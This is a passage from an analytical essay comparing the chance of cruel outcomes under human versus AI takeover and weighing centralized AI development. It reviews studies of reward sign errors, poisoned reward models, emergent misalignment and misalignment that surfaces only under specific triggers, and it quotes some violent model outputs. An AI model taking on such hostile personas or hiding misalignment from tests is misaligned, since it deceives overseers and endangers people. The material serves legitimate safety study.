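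Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a hump-shaped curve against the amount of alignment research. There is almost no risk without any research, because an AI's goals would then have nothing to do with people, and none with perfect alignment. The risk peaks in between, so more alignment research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on. The curve leaves out all other causes of suffering, and Tomasik doesn't recommend doing less alignment research. He would rather see work specifically on avoiding near misses. For example, Gloor suggests giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails a safety check.

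Tomasik also calculates when giving an AI a concern about suffering would backfire. Let 1 be the most suffering the reachable universe could contain, and suppose the future would contain a millionth of that by default. An AI that opposed suffering could prevent at most this millionth, while an AI whose concern was reversed, so that it wanted suffering, would cause nearly 1. If the chance of a reversal is p, the concern on average prevents up to (1 − p) × 10⁻⁶ and adds about p. It therefore does more harm than good if p is above roughly one in a million.

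The same problem doesn't arise for things people want more of. Most possible futures contain very little happiness compared with what the universe could hold, so an AI that minimized happiness by mistake would have little to remove.

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and hasn't decided whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. The threshold depends entirely on how much suffering the future is assumed to contain by default, and that figure is invented. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of all possible suffering, p could be as high as one in a thousand. p should also include only the risk that the concern adds, because an AI with a detailed picture of human values already carries much of the danger of a reversal.

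### A sign error in a real training run

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a sign error of this kind that OpenAI made in a small experiment. OpenAI was training a language model to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of several continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model received a higher reward for text that the second model rated highly. A penalty for straying too far from natural language kept the text readable.

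A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Training therefore pushed the model toward text that people would rate low, while keeping its English natural. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

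This is close to what Yudkowsky feared, because the instructions about what to avoid determined what the model produced. But the researchers noticed the error as soon as they looked at the output. To cause a cruel takeover, an AI with a reversed goal would have to pass every test and be able to seize the world, and its goal would have to concern people's lives instead of the ratings of its text. The incident shows that sign errors happen, but it is weak evidence of how often one would go unnoticed in a high-stakes system.

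Bad data can have a similar effect. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B to prefer harmful answers, each using 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field. The model trained on medical pairs preferred the harmful answer in 99% of medical test pairs, 97% of legal ones and 83% of financial ones. The one trained on financial pairs did so at least 90% of the time in all eight fields tested.

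Ordinary language models changed much less after training on the same pairs. They originally favoured the harmful answer in 13% to 47% of cases, depending on the field, and in 26% to 70% after standard fine-tuning on the medical data. With Qwen3-8B as the base model instead, the figure never rose above 49%. A reversed reward model is worrying because developers could use it to train other systems, but preferring bad advice is very different from wanting people to suffer.

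### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow task can make it hostile in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes generated answers that expressed a willingness to kill humans or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

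The best-known figure, 20%, overstates how common such answers were. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it came from eight questions the original team chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Other training data can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. When someone asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which gives a model a score instead of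 examples to copy. They suggest that general misalignment may be easy to trigger because the model already represents it internally.

They looked for that representation by comparing the model's internal activity before and after training. One pattern, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four models with publicly available weights. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

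On this account, the model has already learned how villains behave from stories, and a small amount of bad data can be enough to make it write like a villain. This weakens the argument that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to people, because villains in stories often want people to suffer.

Some of the answers are cruel. Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it described tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life before shooting them.

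### Whether the remedies work

Schreiber and Goldstein consider emergent misalignment avoidable. They trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. Stopping training earlier prevented it and preserved 93% of task performance on average. However, those two models were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion parameters, and an AI capable of taking over the world may well be larger.

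Wang and colleagues found that further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment. Later work suggests that such cures are less reliable than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model, and it stayed well behaved even after further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the cured model misaligned again.

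Attempts to fix misalignment can also hide it from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When told to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time, and still 22% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples didn't fully remove the misalignment either.

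In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A low rate of misaligned answers in tests therefore can't rule out a hostile character that appears only in certain situations. Developers would find it hard to test realistically how a model behaves when it has an opportunity to seize power.

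### What hostile answers say about a system's aims

A hostile answer shows that a model can produce hostile text and that its training or the question made such text likely. To count towards s_a, an AI would also need to have a stable aim of causing suffering and pursue it through a long series of actions. The evidence that these models have stable aims of any kind is poor.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and counted the incompatible positions in their answers. Leading commercial models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The models with narrow fine-tuning were much less consistent. The one trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked to describe itself. When it was asked how it differed from other assistants, one answer was that it could write malware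 and another was that it was designed for writing romance. Another model, whose training data matched Hitler's biography, was as likely to mention Hitler when asked "Who am I?" as when asked "Who are you?"

An AI's description of itself can also contradict its behaviour, so asking it about its intentions won't always reveal misalignment. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained six versions of one model on different kinds of bad data, and all six often gave harmful answers (*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, 2026). The versions trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice identified with a description of a misaligned AI at least 96% of the time, but those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice identified with an aligned AI every time.

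The hostility also varies by question. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that answers became less evil the further a question was from the training topic, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.86 in four models. Models that were simply told to act evil did not show this clear decline. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers. Both results suggest that narrow training changes some responses more than others, rather than giving the model a single evil character with a single plan.

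When hostile models do state aims, those aims are mostly about power. When asked what they would do with complete freedom, some models in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) named chaos, world domination, self-preservation and personal gain. A ruler with such aims might kill or oppress people but would have no reason to torment them forever.

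None of this rules out a coherent AI that wants people to suffer. A model that changes its identity between answers probably couldn't carry out a takeover, so any AI that succeeded would have to be more consistent than these models. Graham and colleagues conclude that we may learn little about coherent misalignment from narrowly fine-tuned models. They also made some of these models more consistent by adding reasoning to the training data. The experiments are good evidence that hostile characters can emerge unintentionally, but they provide only weak evidence about how often one would survive in an AI capable of taking over.

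### The kind of human or AI that takes over

Davidson expects AI systems to be kinder than people on average. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI and can monitor its behaviour, and even its reasoning, far more closely than society can monitor a person. But s_h and s_a concern only the people and AI systems that take over, not the average person or AI system.

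Davidson illustrates this with two bell curves for how good someone's values are. The human curve is narrow because we know roughly how much people vary. The AI curve has a higher average but is much wider, since we know little about what future systems will value. He draws a line at the point where someone's values are bad enough that they would seize power. Because the AI curve is wider, AI systems below the line can have worse values on average than humans below it.

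AI systems could be better than people on average, even if those that would seize power are worse than the people who would. As an example with invented numbers, suppose people score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, about 2% of people and 16% of AI systems would do so. Those people would average −2.4, and those AI systems −3.6.

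Davidson argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for rules and other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. He therefore treats an AI takeover as stronger evidence that the AI is disobedient than that it has bad values.

The size of this correction depends on how closely respect for rules goes together with good values. Suppose the same shares of people and AI systems would seize power, but now because they have the least respect for rules:

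| Correlation between respect for rules and good values | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.7 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| 0.45 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 |

At correlations below about 0.45, the AI systems that take over have better values than the humans who do. The correlation could also differ between humans and AI systems. It might be 0.8 for humans, because dark traits make someone both crueller and readier to seize power, and 0.3 for AI systems. The averages would then be −1.9 for humans and −0.4 for AI systems. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI systems powerful enough to take over.

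However, these averages are better evidence about v_h and v_a than about cruelty. An AI that filled the universe with worthless machinery would score worse than a selfish dictator who let most people live normally, even though it wouldn't wish anyone harm. The chance of cruelty depends on the worst end of each curve. Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to be at that end, because people can be sadistic or vengeful and an AI with alien values would be neither.

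This reassurance partly conflicts with another of his arguments. He doubts that AI systems will have alien values, and expects them to pursue goals that humans would recognize and mostly approve of. If he is right, v_a is higher, but alien values can no longer explain why an AI wouldn't be cruel. Avoiding cruelty would then depend on developers not rewarding sadism or revenge, but in cases of emergent misalignment, models can produce vengeful text after training that rewarded neither.

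Davidson also warns that future training may not resemble today's. Developers may train AI systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward steady progress and efficient use of resources instead of kindness. An AI trained this way might waste much of the future, which is a reason to lower v_a. But an obsession with finishing tasks doesn't make an AI want anyone to suffer.

### Replies to Davidson

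The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied on LessWrong that Davidson's view is right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. He thought alignment would be easy if developers mainly trained models to predict text and added a little human feedback. But he expected them to rely much more on reinforcement learning that rewards results, which could make alignment much harder. Davidson asked whether harder alignment made takeover worse or only more likely. Hubinger said it did both, because it also leads to worse values in the systems that take over.

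Hubinger's point means that AI takeovers would mostly happen in worlds where alignment is hard. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy and the risk of AI takeover is 4%, and a 25% chance that it is hard and the risk is 28%. The overall risk is 10%, as in the running example, but 70% of that risk comes from the hard case.

Whether this raises s_a depends on how AI systems go wrong in the hard case. If their goals are alien, cruelty might be less likely than in the easy case, where half-learned human values make near misses possible. With a 0.3% chance of cruelty in the easy case and 0.05% in the hard case, s_a is about 0.13%. If hard alignment instead produces hostile systems with a 1% chance of cruelty, s_a is 0.79%. Hubinger's reply supports a low v_a more clearly than a high s_a.

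Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning often produces goals that nobody intended. In one example, a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. The commenter expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder for people to recognize. The commenter also thought that AI takeover was much more likely than human takeover to cause extinction, which almost no competent person wants.

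A third participant was less sure about humans, arguing that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had needed nobody's cooperation and could have replaced anyone with an AI he liked better. The commenter answered that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, such as the desire to be loved or feared, and that AI companions probably wouldn't satisfy them. The commenter added that as long as some humans survived, their situation could still improve.

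If this answer is right, extinction is less likely under a human ruler, but cruelty is still possible. A ruler who wants everyone to cower in fear needs them alive. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, leaving no humans to torment. The more likely AI takeover is to end in extinction, the lower v_a should be and the harder it is for s_a to be high, unless the AI creates new victims.

According to another comment, alignment work matters most in worlds where it only just succeeds or only just fails, because those are the worlds where people could prevent a takeover. An AI that takes over after a narrow failure is more likely to have kept some human values. That would probably make its rule better on average, but it may also put the AI where Tomasik's curve of near-miss risk is high.

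Tomasik suspects that a random change in values is less dangerous in humans than in a near-miss AI. Human brains are similar to one another, and basic instincts make it hard to imagine most people wanting as much suffering as possible, though he makes an exception for religious doctrines of eternal torture. An AI might lack those instincts and pursue a reversed goal even if it understood what its developers had meant. His argument is about most people, while s_h concerns the unusual person who seizes control of the world.

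### What this implies for s_h/s_a

Like s_h, s_a can be broken into steps. The values in this table are invented:

| Step | Reversed values | Hostile character |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI takeovers by a system with this flaw | 0.1% | 5% |
| The flaw survives the AI's reflection and any changes it makes to itself | 80% | 40% |
| The AI wants lasting suffering, not just death or power | 50% | 5% |
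| It acts on this on a huge scale and nothing stops it | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of a cruel outcome | 0.04% | 0.06% |

The total is 0.1%, the figure in the running example. The unlikely step differs between the routes. Developers are unlikely to reverse an AI's values completely, but an AI with that flaw would pursue the worst outcomes without any further motive. Hostile characters are easier to produce, but most seem to want power rather than suffering. The probabilities for the last step are high because an AI that controlled the world wouldn't grow old and might never need anyone to carry out its orders.

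With s_h at 1%, the ratio is 10. In the running example, a large K favours centralizing only if the ratio is below 2, which requires s_a to be above 0.5%. For s_a to reach that level, about 38% of the surviving hostile characters, rather than 5%, would have to want lasting suffering, or 1.1% of AI takeovers, rather than 0.1%, would have to involve reversed values. No experiment comes close to ruling out a one-percentage-point increase in the share of takeovers with reversed values.

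The ratio is just as sensitive to s_h. If people who believe in eternal punishment were only three times as likely as others to seize power, s_h would be about 0.43% and the ratio 4.3. If s_h were 0.02%, the low estimate, the ratio would be 0.2, meaning cruelty would be five times as likely under an AI as under a human.

Some of the uncertainty affects both s_h and s_a, so it cancels out in the ratio of s_h to s_a. If only a huge number of victims can make the future worse than extinction, both should be lower. Doubts about whether any regime could last for millions of years also apply to both, though less to a ruler that doesn't age. Uncertainty about motive doesn't cancel, and the evidence on it favours a ratio above 1. Human rulers have enjoyed torture, and some people sincerely say that wrongdoers deserve endless pain. The evidence about AI systems so far consists only of hostile answers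 from inconsistent models and a sign error that researchers noticed the next morning.

This supports the view that a human ruler is more likely than an AI to choose cruelty, but it doesn't support a ratio of 10 or any other particular figure. Evidence of human cruelty comes from thousands of years of history, while AI systems that could take over the world don't exist yet. If a capable AI consistently tried to make people suffer, in many situations and over long tasks, that would be a strong reason to raise s_a.

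## Whether centralizing AI raises or lowers the chance of cruelty

In the running example, centralizing is assumed to add two percentage points to the risk of human takeover and take four off the risk of AI takeover. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's 2024 paper for Forethought on a single Western project is the most detailed attempt to work out what a merger would do. They count AI development as centralized only if one project does all the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, so several companies working under strict regulation would not qualify.

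### What a merger would change

Merging the American companies would end the race between them, but Davidson and Hadshar expect this to help less than it might seem. Teams inside one project could still race one another. Competition between companies also gives them reasons to scrutinize one another's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

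Centralizing AI development could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen America's lead, and a long lead would give it time to pause when its systems become dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the project. Pausing would also be politically hard for a project founded to beat China, however long its lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states might see a national project as a threat to their security and sovereignty, and respond by racing or by threatening conflict.

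In the comments on the paper, John Wentworth argued that it had left out the most important effect of centralizing, which is that it would probably slow AI progress massively. The paper had treated bureaucratic delay as a drawback that could shrink the American lead. The reply to Wentworth was that delay might also give alignment researchers more time, but that it would be better to slow down on purpose than through incompetence.

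The effect of centralization on security is just as uncertain. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the system, has the system. A single project would have fewer networks to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. It might also employ more people who could leak. In an example from the online discussion of the paper, three laboratories with 100 staff each become a single project with 1,000.

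A commenter imagined a thief with a 50% chance of stealing from a central project. If there were three separate projects, each might attract less effort and face only a 33% chance of theft, but the thief would then succeed at least once 70% of the time. By the same arithmetic, three projects are safer than one only if each keeps the chance below about 21%. Davidson and Hadshar answered that security has to be good enough, not as good as a single project's. They expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. They also think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker groups than from China, which is more skilled than other thieves and would try harder.

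The effect on power is the clearest. A single project could share its power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly, unlike competing companies, wouldn't have to sell access, so its leaders could later reverse that policy. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. This is the main reason they tentatively conclude against centralizing.

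### How much depends on the risk of misalignment

Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and doubt that a merger would reduce it by much. Both judgments matter. Suppose centralizing adds two points to the risk of human takeover, as in the running example, and removes a fixed share of whatever risk of AI takeover there is. With s_h at 1% and s_a at 0.1%, centralizing is worthwhile only if the initial risk of AI takeover is above these levels:

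| Share of AI-takeover risk removed | Cruelty ignored (K = 0) | K = 1,000 | K without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% | 26% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 53% | Never |
| 10% | 10% | Never | Never |

Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at just under 10% and thinks a merger would remove a tenth of it should oppose centralizing, even if they ignore cruelty. If they instead put the risk at 40% and think a merger would remove two-fifths of it, they should support centralizing when K is 1,000 but oppose it if K is high enough.

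One commenter thought the paper's whole argument depended on AI takeover being unlikely, because concentrated human power matters only if humans stay in power. This commenter didn't want a defence department or a company to control humanity's future forever, but preferred almost any human group to a permanent loss of control. The reply was that the case for centralizing would be unclear even if takeover were much more likely, since a merger might intensify the race with China, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

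Another commenter compared building AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. If each draw has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned system, five independent draws give a 23% chance of at least one. The commenter thought a bad draw would do more harm than a good draw could undo, because people are easier to kill than to protect and extortion might be enough to gain power. On this view, an aligned system that arrived three months earlier would be little help.

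Davidson replied that one responsible laboratory could also rescue the rest. It might find and share a way to align very capable systems, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI systems seek power, or show that a careful company can still compete. The commenter gave these a 75%, 30% and 20% chance of meaningfully changing the risk if they happened, but doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors. Davidson granted that the balance could reverse once AI systems could design world-ending weapons. In a later exchange, after several companies had released models that lied to users, he was more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six.

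### Who has to agree before cruelty happens

The number of projects affects how often someone or something takes over. The chance that a takeover ends in cruelty depends more on how many people have to agree to it. Suppose, to use an invented number, that each person who gains a share of control has a 2% chance of being cruel, independently of the others.

If each person independently has a 2% chance of being cruel, a single ruler gives a 2% chance of a cruel outcome. With five rivals, any of whom could bring about that outcome alone, avoiding it requires all five to be decent, so the chance of cruelty is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. With five partners who can act only by majority vote, at least three have to be cruel, and the chance is 0.008%. Cruelty is therefore over 1,000 times as likely with the rivals as with the partners, even though each person is equally likely to be cruel in both groups.

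These figures depend on the number of rulers after a takeover, not the number of projects before it. If five companies compete and the head of one takes over the world, that person rules alone, with a 2% chance of cruelty. If the five companies merge under a board that decides by majority, five partners could end up ruling together, but if they merge under a chief executive whom nobody can remove, one person again rules alone.

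Suppose the five rivals divide the world instead of sharing control of it, so that each rules a fifth and has no power over the rest. The chance that at least one is cruel is still 9.6%, but on average 2% of the world has a cruel ruler, the same as with a single ruler. If value is proportional to resources, dividing the world neither raises nor lowers the expected amount of cruelty. The division matters more to someone who thinks suffering counts no more than happiness. On that view, the world is worse than extinction only if more than half of its resources are used for torment, so at least three of the five rulers would have to be cruel.

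### When the partners resemble one another

The 0.008% figure is correct only if each partner's character is independent of the others'. That's unlikely, because partners often come from the same party, company or army, and the same upheaval may have brought them to power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the route to power favours cruel people and a 90% chance that it keeps them out entirely. If it favours them, each partner has a 20% chance of being cruel, so each partner's overall chance is still 2%.

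| Who has control | Independent characters | Shared route to power | All alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five rivals, any of whom can act alone | 9.6% | 6.7% | 2% |
| Five partners who need a majority | 0.008% | 0.58% | 2% |

If the five partners came to power by the same route, their partnership is about 75 times as dangerous as it looked, though still safer than a single ruler. If all five are alike, for example because they belong to one movement that expels doubters, a vote among them adds no protection.

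Partners may also betray one another. Suppose there's a 10% chance that one partner takes sole control, and that people who do this have a 6% chance of being cruel, three times the usual 2%. Betrayal then adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance of cruelty, far more than the chance that an honest vote would lead to it. If the chance of betrayal reached about a third, the partnership would be as dangerous as a single ruler. A board's voting rules therefore matter less than whether its members can physically stop a colleague who ignores those rules.

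A project with members from several countries would have more varied leaders. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill argues that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. Each country would also insist on checks for fear that the others would dominate it.

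### Threats, spite and theft among rivals

Decentralization can also lead to extremely bad outcomes. For example, extortion by threats of torment requires at least two powers. If the threatened power refuses to give in, the other must either carry out the threat or lose credibility.

Suffering of this kind is instrumental, so s_h doesn't include it, but it could still be worse than extinction. Counting it could change the result. In the running example, centralizing adds 0.016 percentage points to the chance of a cruel outcome. If separate projects led to an equally bad conflict in 1 in 5,300 of the futures without a takeover, and a single project never did, the two effects would cancel out.

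However, a merger of American companies would leave the United States and China as rivals. The danger of threats favors a single global project or an agreement between the powers, and it could count against a purely Western project that made the rivalry worse.

Rivals usually have good reason to settle, because fighting destroys things that both want. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), costly conflicts happen when two sides gamble without knowing how the other bargains. The Center defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent finds the gamble more attractive because it minds the destruction less when its opponent also loses, and enjoys a victory more when its opponent is left with little.

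For example, suppose two powers have 50 units of resources each, and a war would destroy 20 units and give the other 80 to the winner. A power that cares only about its own share gets an average of 40 from an evenly matched war, 10 fewer than in peace. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 62.5%. Now suppose it also counts every unit its rival has as half a unit lost. Peace is then worth 25 to it and an even war 20, so it expects to lose 5 by fighting instead of 10. It will now attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 54%. Two spiteful powers that are both slightly overconfident could therefore go to war when two selfish ones would have made a deal.

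The AI systems that advise or negotiate for each side could be spiteful, as could the people. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* adds that spiteful systems might fail to form the alliances that could deter a misaligned AI. Althaus and Baumann expect people with strong dark traits to be more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise, and worry that AI systems could inherit these habits. The danger grows quickly with the number of powers, because the number of relationships that can break down rises from one with two powers to ten with five.

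The other way decentralization could lead to cruelty is through theft. If more projects mean more thefts, power may pass to people whom no voter, board or government would have chosen. Suppose that with separate projects, thieves would carry out a fifth of all human takeovers, and that a thief has a 5% chance of being cruel while other rulers have a 1% chance. Then s_h is 1.8%. If a single, better guarded project halved the thieves' share, s_h would be 1.4%. With the other figures from the running example, the total chance of a cruel outcome would be 0.100% with separate projects and 0.104% with one. Without the better security, the total for one project would be 0.132%. The better security would therefore cancel seven-eighths of the increase that centralizing would otherwise cause.

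### How rivals protect people from one another

Rivals can also make cruelty less likely. A competing project has an incentive to expose hidden loyalties in another's systems. People who flee a cruel power need somewhere to go, which a world with one ruler doesn't offer. A power that torments its population may face sanctions or invasion, and the threat of these could deter it.

In the example of five rivals who could each cause the outcome alone, the chance is 9.6%, compared with 2% under a single ruler. To bring it down to 2%, the other four rivals would have to prevent about 80% of attempts. Whether they could do this depends on the technology. If attack is much easier than defence, as the commenter with the urn believed, one bad actor may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

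That argument works better for extinction than for lasting cruelty. Someone who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, but a torturer has to keep victims captive and alive, possibly for millions of years, which gives other powers time to find out and intervene. A single bad actor among strong rivals is therefore more likely to kill everyone than to torture people forever. The exception is a power that creates new victims on its own computers, since others might never learn that they existed.

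Rivals could also decide not to intervene because they would lose too much, or they could become as cruel as the power they are fighting. Deterrence requires a credible threat of punishment, and a system trained to punish might learn to enjoy it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants research into punishment policies that would let AI systems deter attacks without making them vengeful.

### Safeguards that work with one project or several

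Some measures, such as training AI systems to be less spiteful, could lower s_h or s_a before anyone settles how many projects there should be. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* judges this training only moderately more likely to help than to harm, because competitors might offer worse deals to an AI that seemed less ready to retaliate. It expects this effect to be small, since competitors would often not know how spiteful a system was.

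Althaus and Baumann propose screening for dark traits in leaders and in the people whose feedback shapes how AI systems behave. They compare this to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators interview former spouses and neighbours. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are cruel, and a test rejects 16 of them and 98 of the other 980. Four of the 886 who pass are cruel, so the chance that a selected candidate is cruel falls from 2% to about 0.45%.

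The test would have to be hard to fool. If cruel candidates learned to hide their cruelty and the test caught only two of the 20, 900 people would pass, 18 of them cruel, and the chance of choosing a cruel person would be 2% again. Even the more accurate version of the test wrongly rejects six innocent people for every cruel one. Althaus and Baumann also warn that a government could misuse such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths. And screening can't stop someone who takes control by force or theft, because it applies only to people who are appointed.

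AI systems that refuse some orders could make cruelty less likely. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* describes a scenario in which a general tells the AI managing a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. An AI that obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating AI systems that don't would comply, while one trained to be a good citizen would recognize the coup, refuse and report him. A similar refusal to help torture anyone would lower s_h directly.

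This safeguard has to be in place before a takeover, because someone who already controls the world can retrain the AI. It also has to be in every system a plotter could use. With several projects, a general whose AI refuses an order can try another supplier. A single project needs only one set of rules, but fewer outsiders could notice if someone secretly changed them. An AI that judges its operators' intentions is also less under their control. If its judgment is bad, the safeguard against human takeover could make AI takeover more likely.

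A time limit could keep an emergency arrangement from becoming permanent. MacAskill's draft treaty would replace the project's first constitution within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that is sooner. Nobody yet knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, but people may do better after more thought and with AI advice. The plan's weak point is that those in charge of the most powerful technology in the world would have to give it up voluntarily at the deadline.

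*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a device that could make this less voluntary. Several foreign governments hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to an American project's data centres, which shut down if too few messages arrive. The project's control would then lapse unless those governments kept renewing it. The project could avoid this by building data centres without the device, so the keyholders would also need to inspect new ones.

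### Who could veto what

MacAskill and Bostrom both want to prevent one person or country from gaining sole control, but they rely on different institutions. MacAskill starts from the idea, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. If AI capabilities then grew fast enough, the project could disarm other powers and stop them from building superintelligence, which would give control of the world to whoever had the final say over the project's AI systems.

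MacAskill therefore prefers a coalition of democratic governments to a company, whose chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented a hundred-million-fold. Including all eight billion people would increase it less than a hundredfold further, and he thinks it could make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join his project.

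Bostrom would instead leave AGI to one or more companies in which people and governments around the world could buy shares. He argues that established property law may withstand pressure better than a new institution, and that rich and powerful investors everywhere would have a reason to defend the company's independence. He describes the result as a kind of "dual veto", because the company and its home government would both have significant power.

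| | MacAskill's international project | Bostrom's shareholder company, based in the US |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Has 52% of the votes, so it decides ordinary matters alone and can block major ones | Can ban products or halt development, but promises not to seize the company |
| The developer | Works under contract | Decides what to build and whom to sell to |
| Other governments | Any four of the nine founding countries can block a major decision | Can buy voting shares, regulate sales at home, seize local data centres and hold shutdown keys |
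| Everyone else | States that stop frontier training get benefits such as restricted access to the AI | Anyone can buy shares, but votes depend on wealth |

MacAskill's plan requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries for major decisions, such as what values the AI should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to kill switches in the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project.

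Under MacAskill's plan, six of the nine founders must agree before anyone can unlock the weights, so four can keep them locked. In Bostrom's example, two-thirds of the keyholders must agree to shut the data centres down. If nine countries had keys, four of them could keep the machines running while the other five objected. MacAskill's rule protects better against a cruel minority, because cruel use of the AI would need broad consent to begin, while Bostrom's protects better against a few countries that want to sabotage or blackmail the project. However, Bostrom's device could use a different threshold, and he proposes it mainly to protect investors.

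Bostrom's dual veto could be very effective on paper. If the company's leaders and the government each had an independent 2% chance of being cruel, and cruelty needed the consent of both, the chance of cruelty would be 0.04%. But Bostrom also expects fast progress to require a close relationship between them. He concedes that the faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people in key positions. The government might also break its promise and seize the company. If there were several competing companies, as his plan allows, another might supply what the first refused to.

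A reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that the plan would legitimize the extra influence of founders and early investors. Bostrom answers worries about inequality by comparing his plan with the realistic alternatives. An American government project would exclude almost 96% of the world's population from ownership and influence. During the Manhattan Project, only a few members of Congress knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

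Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a central project train the models and test their safety, while competing companies adapt and sell them. This would end the Western race to train ever larger models, and the public would still get AI from several companies. It would make cruelty less likely only if those companies got models nearly as capable as the ones the project kept for itself.

### When the risk of cruelty favours centralizing

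For someone with a large K, centralizing is the better choice if it lowers the total chance of outcomes worse than extinction, including those caused by threats between rivals. This is most likely if:

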